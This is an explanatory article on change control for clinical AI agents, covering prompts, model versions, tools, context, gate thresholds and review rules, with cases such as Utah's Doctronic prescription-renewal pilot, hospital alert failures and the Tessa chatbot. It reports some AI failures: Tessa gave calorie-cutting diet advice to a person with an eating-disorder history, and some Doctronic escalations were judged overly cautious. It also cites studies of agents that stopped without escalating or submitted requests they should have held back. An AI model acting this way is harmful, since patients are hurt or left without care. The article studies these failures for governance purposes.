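# Change control for clinical AI agents: prompts, model versions, tools, context, gate thresholds and safety rules

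## What a clinical AI agent consists of and what change control means

A clinical AI agent is a language-model system that reads health data, calls software tools, and drafts or takes actions in care or its administration. It may renew a prescription, prepare an order for a scan or write up a visit. Its behaviour depends on the language model and on the components around it, such as written instructions, database connections, numerical cut-offs and rules about when a person must review its work. Most of these components are easy to edit. Change control means editing them only with a stated reason, a test, a named approver and a record of when the change takes effect.

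Older medical AI mostly did one thing, such as marking a lesion on a scan. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and counted a system only if it pursued a goal through several steps and had at least one working mechanism of an agent, such as planning, tool use, memory or revision after feedback. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what they may do. At level 0 a model explains, at level 1 it extracts and assembles information, at level 2 it recommends, and at level 3 it plans and acts under human supervision, for example by gathering earlier results, drafting an order and queuing it for sign-off. Level 3 is the highest on the scale, but some agents now in use go further and act before any clinician has looked.

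### Agents in use

In January 2026 Utah announced that an agent from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for the state's residents. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the agent may renew any of 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or prescribe controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) predicted that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine.

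It has grown more slowly than that. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites Doctronic's reports to the state, obtained by journalists, which show 2,317 requests from January through September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals and 69% of the escalations, and thought the other escalations were overly cautious. Those physicians worked for Doctronic, so the agreement rates should be read with some skepticism until the state finishes its own review. Nonalgorithmic also mentions 13 renewals with safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

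Utah widened the experiment in October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes four pilots (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have decided to join. The new work includes acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). An AI system may issue a first prescription for acne, but a doctor must still review every case (KLIF, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*).

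Health systems elsewhere are putting agents into clinical documentation and early-warning monitoring. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes how this tends to lead to duplicated agents, unclear ownership, and tool permissions that remain in place after the job they were granted for has ended. It is unclear how common these problems are, because the paper's numerical results come from a simulation with assumed event rates. Fan and colleagues found that the wider evidence on medical agents still comes mostly from public benchmarks, simulated settings, retrospective data and small expert evaluations, so some of these systems have reached patients before there was good evidence from routine care.

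### One request, step by step

The clinic and numbers in this example are invented. The clinic's refill agent handles 1,000 renewal requests a week, 50 of which would be unsafe to renew. The agent reads the patient's chart and laboratory results and gives its conclusion a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.90, the agent sends the renewal. Otherwise, it passes the request to a pharmacist.

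A renewal can be unsafe even if a doctor once had good reason to prescribe the drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* describes a letter in which the board argued that each refill needs a fresh review of dose, side effects and interactions. A critic in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that blood thinners become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Other drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. So the clinic's agent can fail by sending one of the 50 unsafe requests, or by holding back one of the 950 safe ones and taking up a pharmacist's time.

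The software around the model first supplies a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before patient data and user messages. The clinic's prompt might tell the model to renew a prescription only at the existing dose and to stop if a required blood test is missing. The editable part is the prompt's wording.

Next the software adds the patient context, which for this agent means the chart and the laboratory results. Somebody has chosen which records, fields, time spans, documents and memories to include, and that choice determines the agent's context visibility, meaning what it can see when it decides. If the context rule covers only the last six months, the agent cannot see a kidney test from a year ago. Doctronic's agent has a photograph of the pill bottle or old label, prescription data from Surescripts (a network that carries electronic prescriptions in the US) and the patient's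 answers to its questions. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic point out that public materials do not show it can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, weighs whether the state should require access to the patient's existing health record as a condition of the pilot.

In the next step, the model call, the software sends the prompt and context to the language model, which often runs on another company's servers, and gets text back. The clinic can change which model it calls and settings such as how random the answers are. It can request a pinned version, which has a fixed, dated identifier, or use a general name that the provider can point to a newer model.

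A language model cannot open a database by itself. To get a laboratory value, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the details to look up. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. Model calls and tool calls may alternate several times before the agent proposes a renewal. The model's only information about each tool is the tool schema, which describes the tool's name, purpose, parameters and form of results. Staff can add or remove a tool, widen or narrow its permissions, or reword its schema.

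The proposed renewal then reaches a gate, a check that lets an action through, sends it back, blocks it or passes it to a person. The clinic's gate compares the confidence score with 0.90. That number is the gate threshold, the point at which the gate switches from one outcome to another. It is probably the smallest editable part of the agent, a few characters in a settings file.

Safety rules state what the agent must never do or must always do. A rule can be written in the prompt, where the model may fail to follow it, or in code outside the model, where it applies whatever the model writes. Utah's list of medicines works as a safety rule because the agent must not renew any medicine that is not on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, had been removed from the list after safety concerns.

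Requests that score below 0.90 go to the pharmacist. A human-review rule specifies which actions a person must check, who checks them, when, and with what information. Doctronic's contract has a rule in stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. About three months in, the pilot was still in the first stage and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Moving to the second stage matters a great deal even if the model and prompt don't change, because a wrong renewal can then reach the pharmacy before a physician sees it.

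Published accounts of this rule differ from the contract. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase, but the contract has physicians review everything. Nonalgorithmic applies the figures of 250 and 1,000 to requests in each group of medicines, whereas the contract counts patients across the whole system. The parties may have amended the rule, or someone may have simplified it when describing it. A public, dated record of changes would show which happened.

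Last, the software writes the renewal into the patient's chart in the record system and sends it to the pharmacy. The clinic can edit the agent's permission for this step, which determines whether the agent can only draft an order for signature or can also send it.

### Configuration, baseline and silent changes

The agent's configuration is everything editable along that path: the model and its settings, prompts, tools, context rules, gates, and safety and human-review rules. The baseline is the approved configuration against which staff compare changes. A controlled change is an edit with a stated reason, a test, a named approver and a recorded time of taking effect. A silent change takes effect without such a record. The hospital, the vendor that sells the agent or the provider that runs the model can make a silent change, and the clinic may not know about it if the vendor or provider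 made it. A silent change may improve the agent, but a later reviewer still can't tell which configuration produced a given renewal.

Utah has something like a written baseline. Doctronic must follow the proposal attached to its contract, and amending the proposal requires written approval from the director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in consultation with the state's licensing division. This looks like change control, but it is unclear which changes to the agent need approval. In the proposal, the company commits to escalating cases that exceed "predetermined safety thresholds", but the clause gives no numbers for them. The company also tells the state to expect regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters. When physicians judged some of the agent's escalations overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company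 can "tune the system" to approve more. Such a change could affect which patients a doctor sees without contradicting anything in the proposal.

A change record documents what someone edited, why, who approved it, the test results and when the edit took effect. A run record documents a single action and identifies the configuration, inputs and tool results that produced it. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point in its system, but that log will be a full run record only if each entry also identifies the configuration in use at the time.

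### Where change control comes from and how it works

Change control began in hardware. In the 1950s and 1960s, American defence and aerospace programmes were altering missiles and spacecraft faster than engineers could update the drawings. The engineers responded with configuration management. They identified every part and its version, set an approved baseline, required a decision before any departure from it, and periodically checked that what was built matched the documents. Makers of medical-device software work in the same way under IEC 62304, an international standard for the software life cycle first published in 2006. They change a controlled item only after approving a change request, then verify the result and keep a record linking it to the request.

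This arrangement is harder to apply to AI devices because their makers want to update them often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore authorises predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which list changes that a maker may carry out without a new submission. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, draw three practical expectations from the FDA's approach: limits on which parts of the model may change, tests for each category of change, and a link between planned updates and monitoring after release. They also note that evidence is simpler to interpret when a model is locked against changes, but that such a model may need updates just to perform as well as before, because patients and equipment change.

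The usual steps are request, impact assessment, test, approval, release, record and rollback. Suppose the example clinic decides its agent should no longer renew a certain heart-rhythm drug. A pharmacist files a request with the exact edit and the reason for it. Someone then checks whether the list of permitted drugs is in the prompt, in code, or in both, and what would happen to a patient whose request is already being processed.

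Staff then test the edit. In a regression test, they run a fixed set of cases before and after the edit and look for negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Here a negative flip might be a refusal to renew another drug with a similar name. Staff can also run the edited agent in shadow mode, on real cases but without letting its output affect care.

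If the results are good enough, a named person approves the edit and the clinic releases it at a known time, perhaps to a few patients first. The change record should include all of this, along with the test results the approver saw. Rollback means restoring the previous baseline if the edit goes badly. The clinic can do that only if somebody kept the entire old configuration, which may not happen automatically when part of it belongs to a vendor and the model belongs to another company.

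### Six categories of change

Edits to a clinical agent fall into six categories, which can overlap. For example, changing a safety rule in the system prompt also changes the prompt.

- Prompt updates: someone rewords, adds or deletes standing instructions.
- Model version changes: a different model, version or setting answers the call, whether the clinic chose it or the provider did.
- Tool availability and tool schema changes: the agent gains or loses a tool or a permission, or the description of a tool changes.
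- Changes to what the agent can see: different records, fields, time spans, documents or memories reach the model.
- Gate threshold changes: a number such as the clinic's 0.90 moves up or down.
- Changes to safety rules and human-review rules: the list of things the agent must never or always do changes, or a different person checks different actions at a different time.

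## Why an unrecorded edit is a safety problem

Someone with access to the settings can make a change in any of these six categories without writing it down. The case against allowing this has four premises:

1. The agent's behaviour depends on every part of its configuration.
2. A review can explain a past action only if the reviewers know which configuration was in force.
3. A silent change takes that knowledge away.
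4. Clinical reviews owe explanations to patients, staff and regulators.

If all four are true, every edit that can alter the agent's behaviour needs a record. It doesn't follow that every edit also needs a test and an approver. That depends on how much harm the edit could do and on the cost and delay of checking it.

This invented case from the example clinic tests the premises. The refill agent renews a blood thinner for a patient who developed a stomach ulcer last month, and the patient has a serious bleed. Two weeks before the renewal, a staff member had reworded the agent's system prompt to send fewer requests to the pharmacist. The reviewer wants to know whether the rewording contributed to the bleed.

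### How much each part matters

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from agents outside medicine. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) kept the language model fixed and changed only the context in which the agent worked. Agents averaged 4.11 critical failures per evaluation with a poor context, 1.33 with a structured one, and 1.56 with a third that had extra controls. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but an edit meant to make an agent safer won't necessarily do so.

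An edit can also affect some settings much more than others. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) studied agents that respond to posts in public forums. A silent switch to a different version of Claude raised the agent's rate of declining to respond by 25% in a forum about building computers, but barely changed it in most communities on another site.

Studies of software engineering agents disagree about whether the model or the software framework around it affects behaviour more, so it is unclear whether a hospital could safely record changes to only one part. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents with the same model but different frameworks agreed on 85–93% of tasks, while those with the same framework but different models agreed on only 47–88%. On this evidence, a log of model versions might be nearly enough. But *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) found that the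 framework accounted for more of the variation in behaviour than the model did in 44 of 63 comparisons. It is unclear how to reconcile the two results, though the answer may depend partly on whether one counts finished tasks or the steps along the way.

The reviewer at the clinic doesn't need to settle this, because a component with a small average effect can still affect what happens to a particular patient. At 93% agreement, agents with the same model reached different results on 7 tasks in 100. Some of that is presumably chance, since the same agent can also differ between runs, and the figure may not carry over from coding to prescriptions. If it did, it would amount to 70 of the clinic's 1,000 weekly requests.

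A change in how an agent works can also go unnoticed if the agent still finishes its tasks. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that use of a command that reads only selected lines of a file rose from 6.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 57.7% with Opus 5. A clinical agent that made a similar shift might read part of a chart instead of all of it. Most patients would get the same decision, but those with an important note in the unread part might not.

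### Explaining an action that may not repeat

Running the request again is the obvious way to investigate the renewal, but it may not reproduce the action because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same request could end in a renewal on one run and go to the pharmacist on the next, so knowing the configuration may seem pointless.

The reviewer can compare rates instead. Suppose she runs the patient's request 200 times with each prompt, keeping everything else as it was on the day. The agent renews the blood thinner in 2 runs with the old prompt (1%) and in 30 with the new one (15%). If the two prompts behaved alike, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If these rates are accurate, at most 1 in 15 of the renewals under the new prompt would have happened under the old one. So the rewording very probably caused this renewal, though no number of runs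 can make that certain. If the rate had been 15% with both prompts, the reviewer would look for the cause elsewhere.

This explanation is weaker than reproducing the action, but the clinic can still act on it. It requires both configurations. If nobody kept the old prompt, or nobody knows there was one, the reviewer has a single rate and nothing to compare it with.

Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, tried a small version of such a comparison on ChatGPT 5.4. The public interface didn't show the exact model version or allow control over randomness, so nobody could reproduce a run exactly. In each of 190 trials, the model had to imagine two items as solids and pick the harder one. The items ranged from marshmallow to steel and included death and kindness. All 64 pairs that came up more than once had the same winner each time. Changing the language or style around the question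 reversed none of 36 pairs, while changing its broader framing reversed three. The task is very different from prescribing, and one session can't show how a model drifts over months. But the results suggest that behaviour can be steady enough to compare even when exact replay is impossible.

### Hospital alerts that stopped

Hospitals have had a simpler version of this problem for years. Their record systems contain decision-support alerts, which follow fixed rules to, for example, remind a doctor to order a test or warn that two drugs interact. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures of such alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They found one failure by accident, then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts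 by comparing the count during the malfunction with a trend fitted to the normal days.

The accidental discovery concerned amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients would not have triggered an alert for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly, and nobody noticed until February 2013, when Adam Wright was demonstrating the alert and it did not appear. Staff fixed it the next day. By then the system had missed an estimated 9,774 alerts, although one patient could account for several.

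Investigators can sometimes reconstruct a change afterwards, which is an objection to the third premise, but doing so can be difficult. The team tried it with a lead-screening alert for two-year-olds that stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Staff were supposed to log every rule edit by hand, with a reason, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The source code led the team to a little-known automatic log, which showed several edits to the rule, but a software fault had made their order and dates unrecoverable. The team eventually had old backup tapes restored.

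The tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one for the child's sex and one for smoking status, without specifying which values should match, so the rule could never fire. The malfunction lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts, again with many repeats for the same child. The team never found out why anyone had added the conditions, but suggested that an engineer might have opened the wrong rule.

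Reconstruction is sometimes possible, but in this case it was slow and didn't recover the reason for the edit. It also depended on the hospital having written its own record system. Wright and colleagues had the source code, the tapes and the developers to interview, and they note that hospitals with commercial systems may have neither the code nor access to its developers. A clinic whose agent calls another company's model is even worse off. Harada points out that local teams often can't reliably detect that the vendor has changed the version.

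The same study surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one alert malfunction and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed, and 12 mentioned someone disabling or enabling a rule by accident. None was totally confident that the hospital's checks would stop every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very or not at all confident. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the results may not hold for hospitals in general.

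*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 sites in the United States. In 31 cases, the alert had worked at first and broke later. The other 37 alerts had been faulty since they went live, so a record of later edits would not have explained those failures. One hospital's flu-vaccine alert stayed off in two separate years because the person who switched it on each season was on leave. Change control would probably have missed that too, because there was no edit to record.

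### What a review owes

A patient harmed by a prescription renewal deserves to know what happened. The pharmacist needs to know whether the mistake was partly hers, and a regulator needs to know whether the clinic was using the agent it had described. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. A health system introduces an assistant that drafts visit notes and follow-up plans. Months later, its safety office finds a cluster of patients whose abnormal results were followed up late, and the assistant had drafted notes for many of them. The reviewers need to know which version was active at each visit, which prompt templates and settings it used, and how those had changed. According to the paper, in many current deployments these details are scattered across vendor documents, settings, tracking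 tools and email threads.

Even if the clinician who signed the note is responsible for it, she can explain only why she accepted the draft, not why it left out the follow-up or whether the same thing would happen with the next patient. The legal analysis *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* separates clinical errors encouraged by the design of a system's user interface from errors in the system itself. Reviewers who don't know what was running will struggle to tell which kind of error occurred. When an agent acts before any clinician has looked, there may also be no signature to rely on.

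### The Tessa chatbot

In 2023 an American charity could not explain what its own chatbot, Tessa, had done. Tessa was meant to help prevent eating disorders. It only talked, so it was not an agent, but its supplier had made an important change to it.

Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten answers. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how they refined it. Every month for six months, seven reviewers read through its conversations, and the team discussed the problems and tracked each change through to completion. The reading took at most 60 hours in total. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) notes that even this version used a proprietary AI algorithm to help choose responses. The paper also warns against assuming that a chatbot's results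 will stay the same after a software upgrade.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) put a chatbot, Tessa, on its website in February 2022. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added generative AI later that year, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Tessa could then compose answers that nobody had written. In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked it for help. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500–1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May.

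Cass had made the upgrade itself. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the change was part of NEDA's contract, as Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the changes and that it would not have approved them. Her account fits how NEDA described Tessa before the scandal. In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023), published that same month, a spokesperson still called Tessa a "rule-based, guided conversation".

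Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original design team, said in WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she, too, didn't know how the diet advice had got into the chatbot. After seeing Maxwell's conversation, she told Scripps News that there might have been a bug or "a feature turned on".

An earlier sign came in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose "healthy" snacks. Rauws said this text was scripted, not produced by generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described an incident in early 2023, when NEDA told Cass that an answer from the new feature broke its guidelines. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. Someone at NEDA may therefore have seen the generative feature at work without knowing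 what it was.

Both sides may be telling the truth about the contract, because a contract can permit upgrades in general without anyone announcing a particular one. Neither side points to a dated notice in any of these reports. A dated notice would have given NEDA and the researchers a reason to test Tessa again and would have settled the argument about who knew about the upgrade, though it would not have guaranteed safe answers.

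### Would watching outcomes be enough?

A hospital could put less effort into explaining failures and instead monitor what the agent does, restoring the last good configuration whenever results got worse. Monitoring is worth having. In one of the 68 cases that Wright and colleagues collected in 2018, results from an outside service that checked orders for scans stopped arriving for four days, and no user complained. Automated monitoring caught the failure because the number of alerts had fallen from more than 1,000 a day to none.

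Monitoring can show that something has changed without showing what. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, an alert began prompting doctors to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking them. Users complained almost immediately, but it took several weeks to trace the fault to a drug-classification service that had broken after a server restart.

Finding the cause of a problem is even harder when several changes overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding products in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one accidentally kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one added a prompt instruction to write less. Each affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, which the company at first found hard to tell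 from normal variation in feedback. It later measured the effect of the prompt instruction by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, which it could do because it knew what it had changed. Without that knowledge, a hospital trying to restore its last good configuration would have to guess which one it was.

Rare harms are also easy to miss when checking a sample of messages. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports Cass's finding that about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged with Tessa over the last weekend were unhealthy, or one in 1,000. At that rate, someone who reads 100 random messages has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad message. NEDA said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining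 to it, which is hard to reconcile with the screenshots from October 2022. In any case, people at risk of an eating disorder may not recognise diet advice as a fault.

Missing actions are even harder to notice than bad ones. In the 2016 survey, 24 of the 29 officers said they had learned of malfunctions from users, but users mostly report alerts that shouldn't have appeared. If an agent fails to suggest a blood test, the patient sees nothing wrong to report.

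### Which edits count

The last objection is that the argument, if accepted, would require a hospital to log too much. Everything influences behaviour to some degree, including the patient's spelling and the pharmacist's workload, and a hospital can't log all of it.

An edit belongs on the list if, for some plausible patient, it could change what the agent writes, what it does, which data it reads or who reviews its work. This working test keeps the list finite. The patient's spelling is an input to one request, so it belongs in that request's run record. The pharmacist's workload may matter a lot, but it isn't an edit. Correcting a sentence in the system prompt counts because the model reads it and could answer differently, but correcting the same sentence in a staff manual that the agent never reads does not.

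The word "could" must cover unintended effects. In another of the Brigham cases, programmers tidied some code during an upgrade to make it easier to maintain, and they expected no effect on alerts. The system then produced 1,240,017 alerts where Wright and colleagues would have expected 380,835. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and cervical smears. If the programmers had applied the test to the edit's purpose, they would not have recorded it. It is safer to ask whether the agent reads or runs the thing being edited, and to record the edit if nobody is sure, because an unnecessary entry only adds a line to a log.

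The test can also apply to edits made outside the agent. Whoever changed amiodarone's code from 40 to 7099 was working on a drug list and may never have heard of the thyroid alert. The change still meets the test, because a patient who started the drug afterwards would lose the reminder. To apply the test to such edits, staff need a list of the codes, tables and services the agent depends on, and the people who maintain those items need to know that the items are listed.

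## Prompt updates

A prompt update is an edit to the text that software sends to the model along with each patient's data. It can change the standing instructions, a template that the software fills in with details such as the patient's name, the worked examples that show the model a good answer, or the required output format. Anyone with access to the settings can make one without writing code.

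Developers often leave these edits undocumented. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public software projects. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the notes that accompany code changes, and some of those notes said little more than "Update prompts". The projects weren't medical, the data end in August 2024, and documentation habits may have improved since.

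Other software often depends on the output format set in a prompt. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a study of older models, gives an example in which the prompt asked for a field called "answer". When vocabulary elsewhere in the prompt was changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is", so a program looking for the "answer" field would have found nothing.

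### How a wording change spreads through a run

Each decision an agent makes affects the next. Suppose a new sentence in the prompt makes the example clinic's refill agent slightly less likely to look up a blood test. When the agent skips the lookup, it has no worrying result to consider, so it may give its conclusion a higher confidence score. If the score clears the 0.90 threshold, the pharmacist never sees the request, even though the new sentence mentioned neither confidence nor the pharmacist.

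Zhang and Guo (2026) found a similar delay on general reasoning tasks in *AgentDiff*. Rewording a question changed the agent's final answer more often than changing its layout or order, by about 20 percentage points, when both edits altered the text by a similar amount. In the runs they examined step by step, all from one model, the first action usually stayed the same and the reasoning drifted from the second step onward. They edited only questions, so the effect may differ in size for system prompts. Still, a tester who checked only the agent's first tool call could miss this kind of change.

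A prompt's wording can also affect how well an agent uses its tools. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) added a few instructions about long conversations to a standard test's system prompt, and one small model's score rose by about as much as further training usually achieves.

Other edits change when the agent stops. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compared two prompts for coding tasks that were impossible to complete properly. Both let the agent escalate to a human, but one also told it to stop if the tests were logically flawed. With that wording, Anthropic's Fable model shifted from escalating first to just stopping. In a clinic, an agent that stops without escalating could leave a patient's request with nobody working on it. Small changes to the input can also keep an agent from stopping. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), such changes left the typical run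 about as long as before but sent a few runs into something like a loop.

The most relevant evidence on escalation is in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* by Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026). They wrote 400 synthetic episodes, including a refill request, which the agent should answer if the record is complete. It should ask for more information if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient then reports symptoms of an overactive thyroid. The researchers tested five small models with a plain prompt and with one that added a checklist. The checklist included instructions to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information and a warning that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one.

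The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 48% of the required escalations with the plain prompt and 32% with the checklist. Gemma-3-4B missed more with the checklist, rising from 36% to 48%, and often asked for clarification when it should have escalated. A single author decided the correct actions without a panel of clinicians, and larger models may respond differently. Even so, the checklist made one of the five models worse, and it is the sort of edit a careful clinic would make to improve safety.

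### How far clinical answers depend on wording

*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared models' advice with 142 official US recommendations on screening and other preventive care. In the 2026 tests of ten models, the highest rate of agreement was 87.8% with the basic question, 96.0% when the question asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 86.2% when it included worked examples. Removing a remark that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical" advice did not change the highest rate. The researchers changed the user's question, not a system prompt, and used another language model to judge agreement.

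A one-line change to a prompt can also affect accuracy. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review, describes a test of whether models could follow a guideline on preventing heart infections in dental patients. Adding a brief description of the model as an expert raised accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven models.

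Prompt wording can also affect how consistently a model answers the same question. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* measured whether models gave the same advice each time they were asked about a case, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.93 with the default prompt and 0.74 and 0.78 with two others. The typical score across all ten models changed much less. A clinic that tests each case only once could miss a change like this.

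### The CHI-Bench experiments

*CHI-Bench* (2026) introduced a test of long administrative tasks in healthcare, some with steps that the agent cannot undo. Its 75 tasks cover three areas: prior authorisation, where a clinic asks an insurer to approve care; utilisation management, where the insurer decides; and care management, where staff follow up with patients. The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications with 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Graders check the final state of the simulated records and give a partial score from 0 to 1. A full pass requires every necessary check to succeed.

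Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tried several prompts on this test while keeping the model and tools fixed. Their full governance framework was a procedure of about 5,200 characters, which they also condensed to about 1,200. A third version added one sentence to the original prompt, telling the agent to re-read everything it wrote to the records and confirm it was saved. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, on the same 20 tasks from the first two areas.

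| Prompt | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Pooled partial score | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.270 | 0.672 | 0.431 | 2 of 20 |
| Original plus one sentence | 0.403 | 0.870 | 0.590 | 4 of 20 |
| Full framework | 0.156 | 0.750 | 0.393 | 1 of 20 |
| Condensed framework | 0.289 | 0.761 | 0.478 | 2 of 20 |

Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure uses some of the limited capacity a weaker model needs for the task. The one-sentence instruction targeted a fault they had often seen, in which agents acted and moved on without checking that the action had worked.

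But twenty runs are too few to establish that the short prompt is better. If both prompts had a true pass rate of 15%, the second would still come out at least two passes ahead by chance about a quarter of the time. Johnson and Naimi's test of the one-sentence result gave a p-value of about 0.75, so a difference this large would be common even if the sentence had no effect. A clinic would need roughly 200 tasks per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the pass rate from 10% to 20%. The experiment is still a reason to test short and long prompts against each other.

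The full framework did better with some stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate on 25 prior authorisation tasks rose from 24% to 40%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 12% to 32%, but that model's partial score in utilisation management fell by 0.248. These samples are also small, but if the pattern holds, a prompt's test results apply only to the model and kind of work tested.

Johnson and Naimi also rewrote one paragraph of the framework, which had instructed the agent to "drive the case to its correct terminal status". That wording seemed to make one model submit requests it should have held back. The new paragraph listed denying, not submitting, gathering more information and escalating as equally complete outcomes. The score on one persistently failing task rose from 0 to 1. Simply allowing the agent to override a tool's advice had fixed nothing. Nobody has checked whether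 the new wording makes the agent refuse requests it should approve.

The rewritten paragraph became part of the default framework partway through the study, so some earlier results came from the old wording and can't be reproduced with the current version without undoing the edit. Johnson and Naimi disclose this, so readers can allow for it. An undisclosed edit like this in a clinic would mix results from two prompts under one name.

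### Release testing for Hyperscribe

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes larger tests of Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical agent in clinical use that turns the audio of a visit into structured updates to the patient's chart. Before releasing an engineering change, the team ran the new version on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits, and generated ten notes per case. A language model scored the notes against criteria that 20 clinicians had written for each case.

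The team tested seven versions. One that changed prompts and guardrails had a median score of 83.9%, against 84.0% for the baseline. But the lower quartile, the score that a quarter of the notes fall below, dropped from 54.2% to 50.7%. A reviewer who looked only at the median would have missed this drop. The paper gives no margin of error, so the drop could be noise, but it would be worth reading the lowest-scoring notes before approving that version.

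The largest improvement, to a median of 94.7%, came when the team moved to newer models. A later version with shorter prompts scored 94.3%, so the team could save some money with little apparent loss of quality. Shah and colleagues don't report rejecting any version, so it is hard to judge how strict the process was. Several of them work for Canvas, which also paid for the clinicians' work.

A clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the error to vague instructions about speakers in one stage of the process. Hyperscribe can log the prompts, responses and model configuration at every stage, which makes such errors easier to trace. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, clinician and family, and complaints of this kind dropped to two.

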